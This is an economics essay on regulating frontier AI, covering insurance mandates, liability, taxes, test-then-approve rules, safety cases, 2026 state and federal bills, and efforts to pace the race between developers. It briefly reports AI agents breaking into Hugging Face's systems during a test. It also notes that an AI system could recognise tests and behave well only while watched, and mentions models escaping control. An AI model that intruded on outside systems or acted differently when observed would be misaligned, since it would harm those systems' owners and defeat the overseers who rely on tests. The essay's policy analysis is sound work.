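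An insurer could still improve safety without knowing the true risk because, as Trout points out, a premium can be wrong overall and still fall by the right amount when a customer takes a precaution. If the boiler's insurer added a mistaken $3,000 to every premium, the owner's second $1,000 of care would still save him $2,000, so he would still spend it. The insurer does have to estimate correctly how much each precaution reduces the risk.

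The overall level of the premium affects whether the owner runs the boiler at all. A premium $3,000 too high might lead the owner to shut down a boiler worth running, and one too low might keep a dangerous boiler going. For frontier AI, nobody can measure well either the overall risk or how much a precaution reduces it, but ranking precautions is easier than estimating the chance of disaster. An insurer can be fairly confident that a developer that guards its model files is safer than one that doesn't, even if it can't tell whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 0.01%.

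Competing insurers are likely to set premiums too low. The insurer that most underestimated the risk would offer the cheapest policy and win the developer's business. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic insurer decides the premium. Experienced insurers allow for this by charging more when a risk is uncertain, which Trout counts among their advantages over developers. But there is some reason to doubt insurers' judgement on AI. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of the underwriters questioned at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

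### Who would cover the largest losses?

Trout argues that frontier developers should be required to insure against catastrophes but not against everyday mistakes. Insurers already offer policies for everyday mistakes, so he sees little market failure there to correct. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns, because the requirement is meant to put an outsider's money at risk.

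*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) predicted that insurers would respond to catastrophic AI risk by monitoring developers, funding safety research and lobbying for stricter rules, and that they might regulate better than public institutions could. A later article by the same author is more guarded, saying that the full benefit is unlikely without a carefully designed mandate and that public grants for safety research would remain essential.

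A premium alone would do little to prevent a disaster of the size that worries him. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion could cause $500 billion of harm. It spent $0.69 billion on care, which left a 1% chance of disaster. Suppose the law makes it buy another $20 billion of cover, about the most that commercial insurers would provide, at a premium that falls as it takes more care. It would then take account of $120 billion of the harm, so it would spend $0.88 billion on care and the chance would fall to 0.83%. Efficient care would cost $2.30 billion and reduce the chance to 0.2%.

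The insurer could do more by making precautions a condition of cover. It doesn't pay for them, so it has every reason to ask for more, and a developer that must have insurance can't refuse if only one insurer sells it. This is the strongest reason for having a single insurer, but it also calls for caution because that insurer could in effect decide who may build frontier AI.

If the insurer were a mutual, the developers would hold that power. Trout points out that they could elect its board, which would be the closest practical equivalent to letting rivals vote on one another's conduct. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a majority vote greatly reduced the chance of a harmful release. But the members could also set conditions that a newcomer can't afford, or keep the conditions lax because strict ones would slow them all down. Trout says the mandate could protect safety cooperation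 from antitrust law, which makes it more important that someone outside the industry approves the conditions.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up a sum, say $1 billion, and earn interest on it. If a specified disaster happens, they forfeit the money, which goes towards the losses. The arrangement works for hurricanes because wind speed is easy to measure. Leung and colleagues say that nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure for AI. For instance, a bond that paid out when a model went offline would pay nothing if the model stayed online and stole data for a week.

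The remaining possible insurer is the state, which often pays after a disaster whether it planned to or not. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed that the government openly insure the losses that no company will cover and charge developers according to the risk they create. Compensation would be worthless after a disaster that ended civilisation, but the premium would still work as a Pigouvian tax, and the government could spend the money on safety.

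In the example, the state would cover the $380 billion that exceeds the developer's assets and commercial insurance. If the developer spends $0.88 billion on care, the state charges a premium of about $3.2 billion. If it spends another $1.43 billion, reaching the efficient level, the premium falls to $0.76 billion. The saving is larger than the cost, so the developer takes efficient care even though it could never pay for the disaster. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the premium is due before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first.

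All this assumes that the state can tell how dangerous each developer is, and governments have a poor record of charging for risk. The American flood insurance programme has had trouble with both its prices and its finances. Trout describes the federal terrorism programme and the nuclear compensation scheme as charging essentially flat rates, and the terrorism programme collects its charge only after an attack. Both led private insurers to take on more of the risk, which was one of their aims, but there is evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful than similar schemes abroad did. A flat charge would give an AI developer no extra reason to take care, just as a fixed premium gives the boiler's owner none.

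## When do standards, approval rules and taxes work better than liability?

A government that charged each developer for the risk it created would have to inspect the developers first. Once it could do that, it could also tell them which precautions to take or refuse to let them release a system, which are both forms of ex ante regulation. According to Shavell (1984), *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, whether such regulation works better than lawsuits depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each approach costs to run.

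### Shavell's tests applied to frontier AI

If a company understands its risks better than any official does, the government does best to let it choose its own precautions and hold it liable for its mistakes. Frontier developers know more about their own systems than officials do. But nobody has good data on the chance of a catastrophe, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that the developer that releases first will tend to be one that underestimates that chance. Governments also know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know which step in making a weapon a terrorist group failed at, and a regulator that sees every developer's tests can compare them. Developers' knowledge is therefore a reason to use liability for everyday faults, such as a chatbot's bad advice about refunds, but not clearly a reason to use it for rare disasters.

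The case for liability is also mixed on ability to pay, because whether developers can pay depends on the size of the harm. The largest developers could pay $20 billion, few if any could easily pay $500 billion, and none could pay $16 trillion.

The chance that those who cause harm will escape a lawsuit favours regulation more consistently. Hugging Face knew who had broken into its systems and still chose not to sue. Nobody could have sued in June over the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, because even OpenAI didn't discover it until August.

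Liability usually costs less to administer, since courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect. A draft bill that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026 would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year. The centre would prevent enough expected damage to cover this if it cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion failure by 0.02 percentage points. This calculation leaves out developers' compliance costs and customers' losses from delays, both of which could be much larger than the centre's budget.

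Shavell concluded in his 1983 draft of the article that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Frontier AI seems to be one of these activities if the catastrophic risk is real. If it isn't, the remaining risk is mostly of ordinary accidents, which courts can handle.

### Using both at once

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack information, and liability doesn't fully deter companies that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

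Suppose again that a developer that spends *x* billion dollars on care has an accident with probability 0.02*e*^(−*x*). A rich developer could do $500 billion of harm and pay for all of it. A poor one could do $100 billion of harm but owns only $20 billion. Efficient care would cost the rich developer $2.30 billion and the poor one $0.69 billion. The regulator can't tell which is which, so it has to set the same minimum level of care for both.

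| Policy | Rich developer's care | Poor developer's care | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $2.30 billion | $0 | $5.30 billion |
| Best minimum standard alone | $1.79 billion | $1.79 billion | $5.58 billion |
| Liability plus a minimum of $0.69 billion | $2.30 billion | $0.69 billion | $5.00 billion |

The poor developer spends nothing under liability alone, because it has too little to lose. With a standard alone, the minimum is too low for one developer and too high for the other. A regulator that combines the two can set a low minimum to suit the poor developer and rely on liability to make the rich one do more. This example is unusually favorable to the combination. If the poor developer were the more dangerous one, the minimum would have to be higher, and a safer developer would waste money meeting it.

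The combination works only if a developer that meets the minimum can still be liable. If meeting it were a complete defence, both developers would stop at $0.69 billion, and the total cost would rise to $7.39 billion, more than under either policy alone. Any law that offers protection from lawsuits in return for compliance carries this risk.

### Why a tax on harm falls short

A Pigouvian tax would charge developers for the harm their systems cause but let them choose their own precautions. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, studied a tax on the harm that occurs and a tax, due in advance, on the harm the regulator expects. In their model, a single developer that has already designed a system can sell it to some households in the short run, see what happens, and then decide whether to sell it to everyone in the long run. The developer is at least as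 optimistic about the harm to outsiders as the rest of society is.

Suppose a million people would each pay $100 for an AI system. The system has a 60% chance of being harmless and a 40% chance of causing $1,000 of harm to other people for each user. The expected harm is $400 a user, so an immediate release to everyone would leave society $300 million worse off on average. An untaxed developer would release it anyway and collect $100 million.

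Suppose a regulator thinks each $100 sale has a 40% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A tax on actual harm stops the sales if the developer can pay it and agrees with the regulator about the odds, because the developer then expects to owe $400 per sale. But a developer that puts the chance of harm at 5% expects to owe only $50 and goes ahead.

Limited liability causes the same failure even when everyone agrees about the odds. Guerreiro and colleagues model it by capping the tax at the developer's sales revenue. In the example, the developer then owes at most $100 a user, and only 40% of the time. It expects to pay $40 and keep $60, so it releases the system even though it knows that the expected harm is four times the benefit. A tax on actual harm works much like strict liability, except that the state receives the money, so it fails in the same cases.

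A tax on expected harm avoids part of the problem. The regulator estimates the expected harm from each sale and charges the developer that amount, $400, which no developer will pay to earn $100. In the model, the tax leads developers to the right long-run decision even when their liability is limited.

The tax leads to too much testing when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose the developer can first sell to a small group, and that a successful test shows whether the system is harmless. If it is, the tax falls to zero and the developer earns $100 million. A developer that shares the regulator's view puts the chance of this at 60%. An optimist puts it at 95%, so it values the test more and exposes more people to it. With the numbers set out below, a $400 tax leads the first developer to test on 10,000 people, the best number for society, and the optimist to test on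 about 25,000.

To get the optimistic developer to test on only 10,000 users, the regulator would have to charge it $575 per test user. But the regulator can't observe what a developer expects, and every developer would claim to be worried to pay only $400. If the regulator charges everyone the same rate, the more optimistic developers test on too many people and the more cautious ones on too few. Limited liability makes this worse, because if the tax can't exceed revenue, the test costs the developer nothing and it has no reason to keep the test small.

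Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could still work if it confiscated a developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the best plan. Such a tax would have the same effect as a limit.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that a limit works better than a tax when the cost of an extra unit changes little as output grows but its benefit changes a lot, because a small mistake in the tax then causes a large mistake in output. Frontier AI would fit this description if the danger rose steeply beyond some level of capability, though nobody knows whether it does. If it does, a tax set slightly too low could let developers go far past that level.

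A government could instead tax something it can measure, such as computing power. A 10% tax on a $1 billion training run costs the developer $100 million however carefully it tests the model. Such a tax would reduce AI development without rewarding care. It would also make safety research more expensive, since that research uses the same chips.

### Test on a few people, then approve or withdraw

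The best policy in the model has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator lets the developer release the system to everyone immediately. Otherwise it permits a test with a limited number of users. After the test, it either approves the system for general sale or makes the developer withdraw it. The regulator never needs to know what the developer believes. In the example, the developer earns $100 from each test user, so it sells to as many people as the regulator permits, whether or not it is an optimist.

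The limit on users balances what a test might reveal against the harm it might do. Suppose there are a million people, and the chance that a test gives an answer equals the square root of the share tested, so a test on everyone is certain to give one. Each test user adds an expected net loss of $300. If the test gives an answer, there is a 60% chance that society gains $100 million from a safe general release, so an answer is worth $60 million on average.

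| People in the test | Chance of an answer | Expected loss during the test | Expected gain afterwards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5% | $0.75 million | $3 million | gains $2.25 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | $3 million | $6 million | gains $3 million |
| 40,000 | 20% | $12 million | $12 million | breaks even |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | $300 million | $60 million | loses $240 million |

In general, let *N* be the population, κ the number of test users that makes an answer certain, and α the rate at which the chance of an answer rises with the number tested. Let Λ be the expected gain per person from an answer, divided by the expected loss per test user. The best size for the test is

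κ × (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

or κ if that is smaller. In the example *N* and κ are both one million, α is one half and Λ is 60/300, which gives 10,000. This weighs the short run and the long run equally.

The table also shows that nine times out of ten the test is inconclusive and the regulator withdraws the system, despite a 60% chance that it is harmless. Withdrawing it is still the best available choice on these numbers, but it would be hard to defend to the people who wanted the product.

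Financial regulators already use something similar. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since set up their own. Transport authorities have run comparable trials of self-driving cars in limited areas.

Whether the result applies to frontier AI depends on two assumptions. The first is that harm grows with the number of users, so a small test is fairly safe. The second is that the developer can stop the harm by withdrawing the system. These are reasonable assumptions for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not safe ones for a model that could help one criminal make a weapon, or for a model that its developer has already let people download. A test can also cause harm before there are any sales for a regulator to limit, as when OpenAI's agents broke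 into Hugging Face.

The model also assumes that the regulator's estimate of the harm is the right one to use, that the regulator acts only in the public interest, and that everyone interprets a test result the same way. An AI system that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends would defeat the second stage. The model includes only one developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape the rules in their own favour and that high compliance costs could hold back innovation.

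Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's 2023 working paper of the same title, revised in 2024, reached a less favourable result because in its model the developer also chooses how innovative a system to build. By the time the regulator sees a system, the developer has already spent the money on it. The regulator could threaten to reject anything riskier than the ideal design, but developers would not believe the threat, because rejecting a finished system makes the public worse off if a test suggests it does more good than harm. An optimistic developer may therefore build something too risky and expect approval. Testing and approval are then only a second-best policy, because they control releases well but have much less control over what developers build.

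In the same version, society's best choice can be a more innovative system than the unregulated market would produce, because it is safer to attempt an ambitious system if a regulator can reliably stop a bad one after a small test. Critics of approval rules tend to miss this advantage.

### What should a regulator check?

An approval rule can work no better than the standard it enforces. A detailed rule might require 200 hours of testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An inspector can count the hours, and the developer knows before the inspection whether it has complied. But the developer could satisfy the rule with 200 hours of poor tests, and different tests may matter next year.

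A broad principle, such as keeping the risk of mass-casualty weapons acceptably low, still applies when tests are flawed or new dangers appear. But it also lets the developer decide what is acceptable, unless a supervisor knows enough to disagree. For that reason, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommended starting with principles but pairing them with close oversight. Principles need a stronger regulator than detailed rules do, which is a problem for a government that chose principles because it didn't know enough to write the rules. It is probably sensible to write detailed rules where the value of a precaution isn't in dispute, such as reporting an intrusion within a fixed number of days, and to use principles for the rest.

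Regulators can make developers do more of the explaining by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long done this. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer might offer. The developer could argue that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it can be trusted not to try. For much more powerful systems, the developer might have to rely on other AI systems whose advice it has reason to believe.

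The developer writes the safety case, so the regulator has to find any weak steps in it rather than think of every danger itself. Two cases could look equally thorough on paper but differ greatly in how likely they are to fail. If a case depends on three independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is about 14%. If it relies instead on two independent safeguards, either of which would be enough by itself, and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25%.

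Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. A frontier developer that had released several models without a disaster could easily make the same mistake, based on a much shorter record.

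### Private regulators with a government licence

If governments can't hire enough people who understand frontier AI, they could license private companies to regulate developers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes and license regulators that could show they achieved them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to make AI safe, and could pay salaries that a government agency can't.

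The regulators might also compete to be lenient. Suppose two regulators each charge $10 million, but one delays a release by three months and the other by a week. In the early-release example, releasing three months earlier is worth $2 billion to the developer, so it would choose the lenient regulator even at a hundred times the fee. Only the threat of losing its licence would restrain that regulator, and the government would have to notice the leniency before a disaster revealed it. The government would therefore still need much of the expertise that the plan was meant to save it from hiring.

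Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes making the arrangement voluntary. Developers that joined would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. That protection would give developers a reason to join, but it would also remove the liability that made the richer developer in the earlier example do more than the minimum. Lawsuits over misuse are hard to win anyway, so Ball's plan could still reduce the danger if private bodies set standards well above what developers would otherwise do. If they set low standards, victims would lose their claims and get little safety in return.

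California legislators put parts of both ideas into bills in 2025. SB 813, as amended that spring, would have the state attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself against injury lawsuits. The bill is meant to make developers take more care, but it could leave more harm uncompensated. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and would restrict conflicts of interest. It addresses a lack of information, since people who read an audit usually can't tell whether the auditor was any good. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. Virginia has a law on independent verification organisations, the name American bills use for private bodies like those in SB 813. It imposes no duties and only has officials study whether the idea would work, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

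There is good evidence from pollution auditing that auditors' pay affects their honesty. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and whose work was sometimes rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Honest auditors would help with AI too, but they would not be enough, because the chance that a model will escape control is much harder to measure than air pollution.

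### Laws on the books at the end of 2026

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, and states were writing their own (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three states and the European Union have laws aimed at the most capable models.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Timing | Penalty | Failure addressed |
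|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish reports on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Missing information, and weak care if a developer breaks its own plan |
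| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Similar to the other two states, plus third-party audits | Enacted in 2026 | Only the attorney general can enforce it | Missing information, including whether a developer keeps to its plan |
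| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation for all; for the most capable, also testing, reducing serious risks, security and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Missing information and weak care |

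The American laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. That helps customers, investors, other governments and victims trying to prove negligence. But a developer writes its own safety plan, so a cautious plan exposes it to more penalties than a vague one. DLA Piper notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits. Audits at least make it harder for a developer to publish a good plan and ignore it. The European rules go further by requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks as well as describe them.

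The penalties differ much more than the duties do. By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in about eight minutes, while 3% of its yearly revenue would be almost $2 billion. A $1 million fine gives a developer almost no financial reason to delay a valuable release, though it still brings bad publicity, and a developer could commit several violations.

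None of the four laws provides compensation for victims. The fines go to the state, so victims are left uncompensated for any harm that a developer can't pay for or doesn't have to.

### What Congress is considering

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Saxena, these developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. The bill therefore mainly addresses missing information, and secondarily the problem of developers taking too little care.

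Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would also let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a copy of each order. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would carry a fine of up to $10 million each per day, and wilful violations would be a crime (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). In the early-release example, a three-month head start was worth $2 billion, or about $22 million a day. A developer with a single violation might therefore find the fine worth paying, though the threat of prosecution would probably worry its executives more.

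The bill has changed since July. The original would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Rules about release can miss this danger because it arises inside a developer before the developer sells anything.

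A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, addresses weak care. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended. Defying an emergency order would bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, again slightly less than the value of the head start in the example. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a developer doesn't offer to others, so it apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Yet the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that break-in.

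Senate Republican leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks by October, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Too little of the bill was public to tell which market failure it would address.

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it with members of Congress. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The framework behind it would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer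 regularly and tell the department about any imminent danger within 72 hours. The News International adds that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Developers therefore couldn't make payment conditional on a favorable review, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government could act first and defend its order afterwards.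 Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold. It also has a recent grievance, because US export controls forced it to suspend access to two of its models for more than two weeks in June. Its draft would stop every agency except the Department of Commerce from suspending a model.

Under the two-stage rule of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer with a risky system can't sell it widely until the regulator has seen the test results and approved it. But under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the developer can release the system unless the government shows that a disaster is imminent. A release that added one percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion failure would cost society an expected $5 billion, but it would be difficult to convince a judge that a 1% risk was imminent.

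## What could limit the speed of the race?

Even if every frontier developer had to pay for all the harm its systems did, and could afford to, it would still want to beat its rivals. In the early-release example, a three-month head start is worth $2 billion to a developer. Suppose all of that comes from rivals, and the early release adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $500 billion failure. The developer expects to pay $0.5 billion in damages and come out $1.5 billion ahead, so it releases early. Leaving aside what customers gain from earlier access, society is on average $0.5 billion worse off, because the $2 billion is only a transfer from the developer's rivals.

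Its rivals can make the same calculation. If four developers all release three months early, none gets a head start or gains the $2 billion, but each adds $0.5 billion of expected harm and expects to pay for it. They would all be better off if they all waited. But a developer that waited alone would save $0.5 billion and might lose much more in business.

A safety standard can leave the incentive to race in place. If the law requires two months of testing before any release, every release comes two months later, and the developer that finishes training first still reaches customers first.

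A tax could cancel the incentive if it covered both the harm and the business taken from rivals, which in this example total $2.5 billion for three months. But the government would have to know how much of the developer's gain came from rivals, because taxing new wealth at that rate would discourage useful progress. The main alternative is to limit the pace directly.

### One limit for every developer

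AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when developers in one country, or everywhere, build AI above a specified level of capability. A government could do this by limiting the inputs to development, such as the share of computing power each developer spends on capability research. Gan's common rule works this way, and in Gan's model it cut the risk far more than one developer's restraint did. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from work for customers, which runs on the same chips, and a developer with better algorithms would still pull ahead. A limit on capability would avoid both problems, but it would rely on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

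Someone also has to enforce the limit. If all developers slow down equally, they keep their places in the race, so, as Gan points out, a developer that secretly speeds up still improves its chance of winning.

The AI Futures Project also considers a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company's work creates, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's worked example with three companies, the cap lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are judgements.

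Gan's model takes as an input the AI Futures Project's guess about how well a cap would work, so its estimate of how much delay helps can't confirm that guess. Gan treated the cap as a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues, and asked how fast researchers would have to learn for the probability to fall to 40%. A year of learning would have to cut the later danger, *H*, from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, because existing systems are still dangerous, and the total of 0.51 gives a probability of 40%.

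A cap on each developer's risk could still change what wins the race. If a developer can't move on to a more capable system until assessors accept that the risk is low enough, extra capability research wouldn't help it while it waits, but extra safety work might get it approved sooner. This is an improvement only if the assessors can distinguish real safety from a persuasive report. The cap would also have to tighten as the number of companies grew. If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Keeping the total to 10% would mean capping each company at about 3.5%.

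### Would dearer computing power help?

A government could slow everyone down by making computing power more expensive. The objection in the previous section was that this also makes safety research more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) works out when the policy would help despite that effect.

In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety. If it spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, then

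performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × performance^(−θ)

The constants *A* and *B* set how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β set how quickly the results of each improve as spending grows. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). In the table, α and β are both one half, and the starting chance of avoiding a disaster is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

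| θ | Odds after doubling all spending | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.7 to 1 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 6.4 to 1 | 86.4% |

Cheaper computing power lets developers buy more of it for both performance and safety. If developers are identical, this raises the risk when θ is above α/β and lowers it when θ is below. A tax on computing power has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which case applies to frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite some early evidence that safety improves with computing power much as performance does, but note that there is far less research on safety. That evidence comes from language models of 2021 and 2022, so it is a poor guide to how hard it would be to control a much more capable system.

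The government could also subsidise computing power for a single developer. A small subsidy can increase the danger, for the same reason that a general price cut can. A large enough subsidy drives the risk towards zero, because rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the developer cares about performance only as a way to win. Such a subsidy would also create something close to a monopoly.

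Moderate subsidies are harder to target. Jensen and colleagues tried halving the price for one of two developers when one was twice as productive as the other. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one, because a longer lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. If safety gets harder still, it is best to help neither. If safety doesn't get much harder and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because otherwise it falls further behind and neglects safety.

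Helping the more careful developer can backfire. It is reliably better than helping the rival only if the rival thinks safety takes almost no effort and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because the more worried one will sacrifice less safety if it falls behind. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns in numerical solutions for many sets of values but did not prove them.

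These subsidies all pay for chips that a developer can use either for safety or to race faster. A government could offer the discount only to developers that meet a fixed level of safety, an option Jensen and colleagues leave to later research. A subsidy that made safety research more productive would help, though in Gan's model developers offset part of the gain by racing faster.

### What the industry asked for and what it signed

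On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was narrower than urging the government to slow AI down, which is how CNN described the request. The signatories did not say when the tools should be used, so a developer that expects to need a slowdown later gives up very little by signing.

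OpenAI wrote in a blueprint for federal legislation that democratic processes, rather than any single lab or company, should decide the pace of AI. This is consistent with the economics, since no company gains by slowing alone, but it also lets a company keep going until Congress acts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less sympathetic, calling rival labs' talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his own chief scientist signed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

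In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the call to slow down (Chen, *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, 2026). Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

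Two companies promised to take the step that least affects their position in the race, since having an evaluator on site doesn't slow anyone down. If the evaluators' contracts let them share what they see, this step could still make the second one easier by shortening the time a developer can hide its progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company committed to four layers of control:

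- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities, and stop them from breaking into outside systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

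The accord has no legal force and no penalties, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. Companies also don't have to publish what their auditors find. The accord sets no limit on speed, so making it law would oblige every company to keep its controls but still let each develop as fast as it liked.

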